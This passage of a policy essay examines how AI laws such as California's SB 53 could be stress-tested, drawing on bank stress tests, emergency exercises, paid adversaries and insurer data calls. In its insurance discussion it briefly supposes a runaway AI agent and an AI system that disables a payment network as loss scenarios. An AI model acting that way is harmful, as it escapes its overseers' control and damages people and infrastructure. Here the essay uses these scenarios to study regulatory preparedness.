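California could therefore gain as much by letting an agency update its threshold within a year as by cutting it tenfold. The faster procedure would also cover fewer harmless models than the lower threshold would. The EU's power to designate smaller models adds further protection because it doesn't depend on computation, but somebody has to notice the model first.

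A European developer also has a stronger incentive to comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with \$20 billion in revenue, the maximum is \$600 million, compared with California's \$1 million per violation.

But the EU law is weaker than California's on internal use. It generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that used its best model only internally could have no obligations to the Commission, while a large developer would still have to send California its quarterly summary.

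## Do the lessons from banking carry over to AI, and who should run the tests?

SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions but doesn't assign anyone to look for scenarios in which the law would fail. In American banking, the Federal Reserve runs the stress tests, and it has a clear pass mark, decades of data and the power to act on the results. But these tests examine banks, not the rules that govern them. In 2020 the legal scholar Matthew Turk made the unusual proposal that regulators also stress-test their own rules.

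### What banks have and AI rules lack

In both banking and AI, disasters are rare, so people stop thinking about them, and the firms that cause one bear only part of the cost. Van Loo's *Stress Testing Governance* treats the combination of great social harm and costs that firms can ignore as the main sign that a compulsory test could help. Lawmakers who fear that strict rules will drive companies abroad can take some comfort from banking, where regulators in many countries copied the American test without a treaty. But each country had its own reason to test its banks, because a failed bank does most of its damage at home, whereas a dangerous open-weight model can do damage anywhere.

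Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote the banking paper, one of eight case studies Microsoft published on how other fields test risky products. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* contrasts the strict pre-approval tests in aviation, nuclear energy, medical devices and medicines, which give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt, with the more flexible tests in cybersecurity and bank stress testing. These flexible tests may be used to reveal risks rather than to trigger enforcement.

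The flexible approach suits AI rules, because their success depends on a changing environment. But it doesn't describe the American bank test well, since that test's result has set each large bank's capital requirement since 2020. It fits Barr's proposal to separate the test result from the capital requirement much better. Microsoft also has a reason to prefer tests that don't lead to enforcement, because it would have to obey many AI rules.

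A bank's health can be summed up in its capital ratio, but AI rules have no equivalent number. The best reply to this objection is that a test only needs a pass mark that is fixed in advance and checkable, such as the assumed requirement that SB 53's full duties cover 80% of the models with a dangerous ability. The capital ratio is also an incomplete measure, since Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of capital on paper when its depositors withdrew their money. But a single number does let a regulator compare 32 banks and add up their shortfalls. A late incident report and an evaded threshold can't be added together, so a test of an AI rule will produce a list of weaknesses rather than an overall score.

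Even long data records can mislead. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". The Federal Reserve's scenario of February 2020 didn't mention a pandemic, although Van Loo counts four near misses between 2002 and 2012. Still, bank supervisors can check their models against real losses afterwards, which nobody can yet do for a model of an AI law.

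More capital helps a bank whatever caused its losses. The nearest equivalent for an AI rule is the ability to change it quickly. An agency that can amend a rule in six months instead of two years is better protected against any failure that new wording can fix, including ones nobody predicted. Faster amendment doesn't help when a foreign developer ignores the rule.

In 2009, the Treasury had \$700 billion from Congress to back its promise to support weak banks. Judge argues in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that this money made regulators willing to run a rigorous test, since they hesitate to reveal bad news publicly when they can't contain the consequences. Barr agreed in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), and added that using public money made rigour and transparency doubly important. European regulators had no such fund, and in 2010 they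 passed banks that soon needed rescuing.

This lesson applies directly to AI. An agency that finds a weakness in a law but cannot fix it would only be publicizing the weakness, so it has a reason not to look very hard. Legislators should therefore decide how they will fix failures before they commission a test.

### Two comforting claims about the bank tests

The case for AI regulators copying the bank tests is stronger if banks have not gamed the tests much and if the tests worked because of an independent supervisor.

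The evidence on gaming is mixed. Cornett and colleagues compared banks just above and below the size at which the tests applied. The tested banks seem to have gamed the tests mildly, since they paid shareholders less than the others did in the quarter before a test and more in other quarters. The data end in 2013, about two years after the yearly tests began, so they don't cover the macro hedges of the late 2010s. Schneider and colleagues found that large banks were more likely than others to fail for a given set of projected losses. This is evidence that the Federal Reserve didn't favour large banks, but it is little help in judging whether the banks disguised their risks.

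Citigroup failed its stress test in 2014 and its shares fell about 6%, so gaming does not seem to have made the tests meaningless. Nobody has measured how much risk gaming has hidden.

The case for independence rests on two comparisons. The independent Federal Reserve ran a credible test in 2009, while OFHEO, which relied on Congress for its budget, let its model become outdated. Europe's 2014 test, which involved the European Central Bank, was much better than the earlier ones. But independence wasn't the only difference. The \$700 billion backed the Federal Reserve's test, and the 2014 exercise added the review of loan quality. Independence also didn't stop Congress from passing the 2018 law that delayed Silicon Valley Bank's first test.

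The Federal Reserve's legal status as a central bank did not settle who controlled its stress test or protect the test's design from pressure, though outside pressure isn't always bad. According to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, reforms in 2019 reduced the data that the Fed publishes and the number of banks covered. One day before the banks sued, the Fed promised to open its models to comment (Reason, 2024). The following May, it agreed to disclose them by 30 September while the lawsuit was on hold, according to a court filing described in *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

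Independence therefore seems helpful but not decisive. A body that tests AI rules would need its own budget, the right to publish its findings and somebody able to act on them, but it could have all three without being as independent as a central bank.

### Exercises that did not improve readiness

Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, studied a broader group of tests, including exercises in which public agencies role-play their response to an emergency. Several closely resembled a disaster that later happened but still didn't prepare the agency for it.

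In the late 1990s, Louisiana asked FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to simulate a catastrophic hurricane. FEMA delayed the exercise for more than five years. In 2004, about 300 officials finally worked through a simulated storm that brought 20 inches of rain to the New Orleans area and left 1.1 million people homeless. Hurricane Katrina brought 18 inches the next year and left a million homeless. But FEMA had cut the exercise's funding, so the exercise didn't cover what to do if water broke through the levees. It also left out evacuation before the storm. Local officials applied what they had learned, but FEMA did not, partly because its director hadn't taken part.

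In 2019, the federal health department ran an eight-month exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a pandemic that infected 110 million Americans. It involved 12 federal agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The exercise correctly predicted shortages of ventilators and syringes, but it did not cover how quickly the country could expand virus testing. South Korea had learned the importance of expanding testing quickly from an outbreak in 2015, and had passed a law to approve test kits immediately in an emergency. Within a week of its first COVID-19 death, it was testing 10,000 people a day.

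Van Loo identifies four faults and a remedy for each.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies take part voluntarily | FEMA delayed for five years and its director stayed away | Congress requires regular tests and the presence of agency heads |
| Results stay secret | The public saw the draft report on Crimson Contagion only after a leak | An outside body oversees the test, and agencies normally publish the results |
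| Scenarios lack imagination | Nobody asked about virus testing | A senior official has the job of finding unfamiliar threats |
| Nobody judges the agency | Deaths were fixed in advance, so good decisions couldn't reduce them | The report grades the agency and estimates the lives and money its choices cost |

The last fault is easy to repeat in an exercise about AI. If the script for a cyberattack sets the damage at \$5 billion whatever officials do, the players can't find out whether a faster reporting deadline or a power to cut off the attackers would have helped. The damage has to depend on what the law lets officials do.

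Van Loo's cases are not a fair sample, because they are mostly exercises that were followed by disasters, and there may be no disaster to study after a successful exercise. Van Loo acknowledges that there is little direct evidence and calls the recommendations working hypotheses. There is better evidence that exercises help individuals, since pilots and nurses perform better after practising emergencies in a simulator. Organisations are harder to change, and the recommendations are plausible mainly because each would have removed an obstacle in at least one of the cases.

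### Who could run the tests

Each possible operator has something the others lack.

| Operator | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | Can demand data and act on the result | Marks its own work |
| A legislature's research service | Independent of the regulator, used to auditing agencies | Works for the people who wrote the law |
| An AI safety institute | Knows what current models can do | Often relies on companies for access |
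| Paid adversaries | Have a motive to find failures | May submit far-fetched ones, or work for the companies too |
| Insurers | Practised at estimating losses | Little experience of AI, and no interest in harm they don't cover |

A regulator is a poor choice as the only tester. In 2009, the American comedy show *Saturday Night Live* had its Treasury secretary replace banks' grades with a "PASS/PASS system", and the suspicion of leniency would apply even more to an agency testing its own rule. Van Loo suggests the Government Accountability Office as one of the simplest places to put oversight. It audits federal agencies for Congress and has already studied how 24 agencies manage risk. A similar body in a state legislature could publish results that the agency dislikes, though it might be gentler on the legislature's own law.

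AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models, could keep the trajectories up to date, but they often rely on companies to give them access voluntarily. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes Microsoft's agreement to work with Britain's AI Security Institute on evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. An institute that needs such agreements may be reluctant to publicise a loophole that its partners use.

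Paid adversaries are common in cybersecurity. Companies hire outsiders to try to break in, including by phoning staff for their passwords or posing as pizza deliverers, and software makers reward people who report flaws. A legislature could offer \$50,000 for each way around an AI law that a panel accepts as plausible, so twenty successful entries would cost \$1 million. Entrants would have to declare any AI companies they work for.

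The companies under the rule should not choose or pay whoever runs the test. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies helped design some of those securities. Many of the securities got top ratings and then collapsed in value.

It would also be better for two bodies to run the tests than one. For bank tests, the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that banks and supervisors build separate models and run them at the same time. An AI agency and a legislature's auditors could do the same, with adversaries proposing scenarios to both. If the two disagreed about where a law fails, legislators would know which step in the reasoning to examine.

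### Asking insurers to estimate AI disasters

The United States already makes insurers estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI, modeled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. Under that program, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays most of the losses above a certain level.

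Since 2016, the Treasury has run a yearly "data call", which became compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. It works as follows:

1. The Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario. In 2026, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury supplies the exact location of the crash and assumes that cloud services return within 168 hours.
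2. Each insurer estimates its losses from the scenario.
3. The insurer divides the losses between itself and the government. If its deductible were \$200 million and it paid 20% of the rest (invented figures), a \$1 billion loss would cost the insurer \$360 million and the government \$640 million.
4. An outside organisation combines the answers and sends the Treasury anonymous totals.

At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs \$4 million to \$7 million a year. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than \$240 billion. The AI version would replace the terrorist attack with, say, an AI system that disables a payment network. Carpenter and co-authors argue in *Dark Speculation* for the same approach of first imagining catastrophes systematically and then estimating them.

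An insurer can answer a data call by estimating what a given event would cost. Setting a premium also requires estimating how likely the event is, which is harder. This weakens one reader's objection that insurers have already refused to cover AI risk because they can't quantify it.

The same distinction weakens one of the proposal's arguments. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. But if the Treasury gives insurers an implausible scenario, they will estimate its cost, and the people who write the scenario would still have to judge its plausibility. A high response rate also doesn't make the estimates accurate, and insurers could miss uninsured damage. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, which would make its cost far harder to estimate than that of one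 attack on a known site.

As proposed, the data call would estimate losses from disasters but would not test any rule. It could also test rules if the Treasury ran each scenario twice, under a different rule each time. Suppose insurers put the losses at \$20 billion if officials learn of a runaway AI agent after two days, and at \$35 billion if they learn after 15. The faster reporting deadline would cut losses by \$15 billion in that scenario, or by an expected \$15 million a year if the scenario had a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The 2026 terrorism scenario has Van Loo's fourth fault, because it fixes the outage at 168 hours and no policy can shorten it.

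Some people want insurers to go further and police AI companies. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that insurers gain from reducing risk, because lower losses mean cheaper policies and higher profits. Car insurers already offer safety training and monitor driving. But insurers are pulling back from AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for AI mistakes. OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, according to EconoFact. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

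Those limits weaken insurers' incentives where the danger is greatest. Suppose a policy pays at most \$1 billion, and a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a \$50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth \$50 million a year to society but only \$1 million to the insurer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, funded jointly by the AI companies, that would enforce standards and review its members' incidents. Each company would have a reason to worry about its rivals' carelessness. But the members might agree on standards that are easy to meet, and the insurer would be testing companies rather than laws.

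### What should follow a failed test

Testers should at least publish their findings. Publishing costs little, and outsiders can use the findings, as they could have used the published bond holdings to see how weak Dexia was. Publishing may alert companies to a loophole, but this risk is usually small because large companies have lawyers who will find it anyway. Testers could withhold details for a few months if officials can close the loophole in that time.

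Publication alone may change nothing, so Van Loo would also require agencies to act on the results or explain why they haven't. An AI law could set a deadline for this, perhaps 90 days, and require a draft amendment where the law needs changing. Van Loo suggests that a financial crisis exercise could produce draft legislation, among other things. In 2020, Congress had only days to write a \$2.2 trillion rescue package, while lobbyists pressed for favours. A draft written before a crisis would give legislators an alternative to the plans that AI companies are preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe.

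In banking, a poor stress-test result automatically raises a bank's total capital requirement, as American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* describes. This works because the formula is exact, the increase is proportionate, and the bank gets a new result in the next test. The automatic increase also gave banks something to sue over. Changing AI developers' legal duties because of an imagined event would invite the same challenge, and the evidence for the change would be much weaker.

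It would be safer to use the test to choose a trigger and a measurement to determine when it has been met. For example, SB 53 could lower its threshold tenfold whenever the computation needed for a dangerous ability has fallen more than threefold over the past year. That trigger is just under the 3.2-fold yearly fall at which the law's yearly review fails. Suppose an ability needs ten times the threshold today, and the requirement falls tenfold in a year. The ability would reach the old threshold just as the change took effect, and the new threshold would give legislators another year. Somebody would still have to make a measurement that companies couldn't easily dispute.

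Expiry, in which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, puts the most pressure on legislators, but it can help a law's opponents. If a law fails its test because it is too weak, they could get rid of it by blocking a replacement. If the chance of renewal in time were 60%, a failed test would have a 40% chance of leaving no law at all. Expiry makes more sense when a rule fails in the slow future because it imposes costs with little benefit. The default after a failed test should therefore be a duty to strengthen a rule that misses dangers, and expiry for one that has become an unnecessary burden.

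### The politics of choosing scenarios

People will fight harder over the choice of scenario when a failed test has greater consequences. SB 53's yearly review passes if training gets 2.8 times cheaper each year and fails if it gets ten times cheaper, so a government that likes the law and an opponent who wants it replaced could each choose a respectable forecast that gives the result they want. Supporters of light regulation could choose a plateau, in which almost any strict rule looks wasteful.

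Banking regulators have faced the same pressure from both banks and national authorities, despite having much better data. Van Loo adds that a president has a reason to prefer flattering evaluations, because failing agencies reflect badly on the White House. In its hurricane exercise, FEMA could drop the hardest questions without falsifying anything, because it controlled the money.

An independent panel would help, but a government can fill a panel with its allies. A more reliable protection is to report breakpoints instead of a pass or fail in one chosen scenario. A finding that the review breaks at a 3.2-fold yearly fall is the same whoever commissioned the test, and readers can compare it with their own forecasts. When bank tests need complete scenarios, Feldberg recommends using several. For an AI law, supporters and opponents could each nominate one within agreed limits, and the testers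 could publish them all before calculating any results.

Some decisions should remain political. Whether a law ought to cover 80% or 95% of dangerous models depends on how much risk people will accept and what they will give up to reduce it. Legislators should set that threshold publicly before the test begins, because afterwards they will know which threshold lets their law pass the test.
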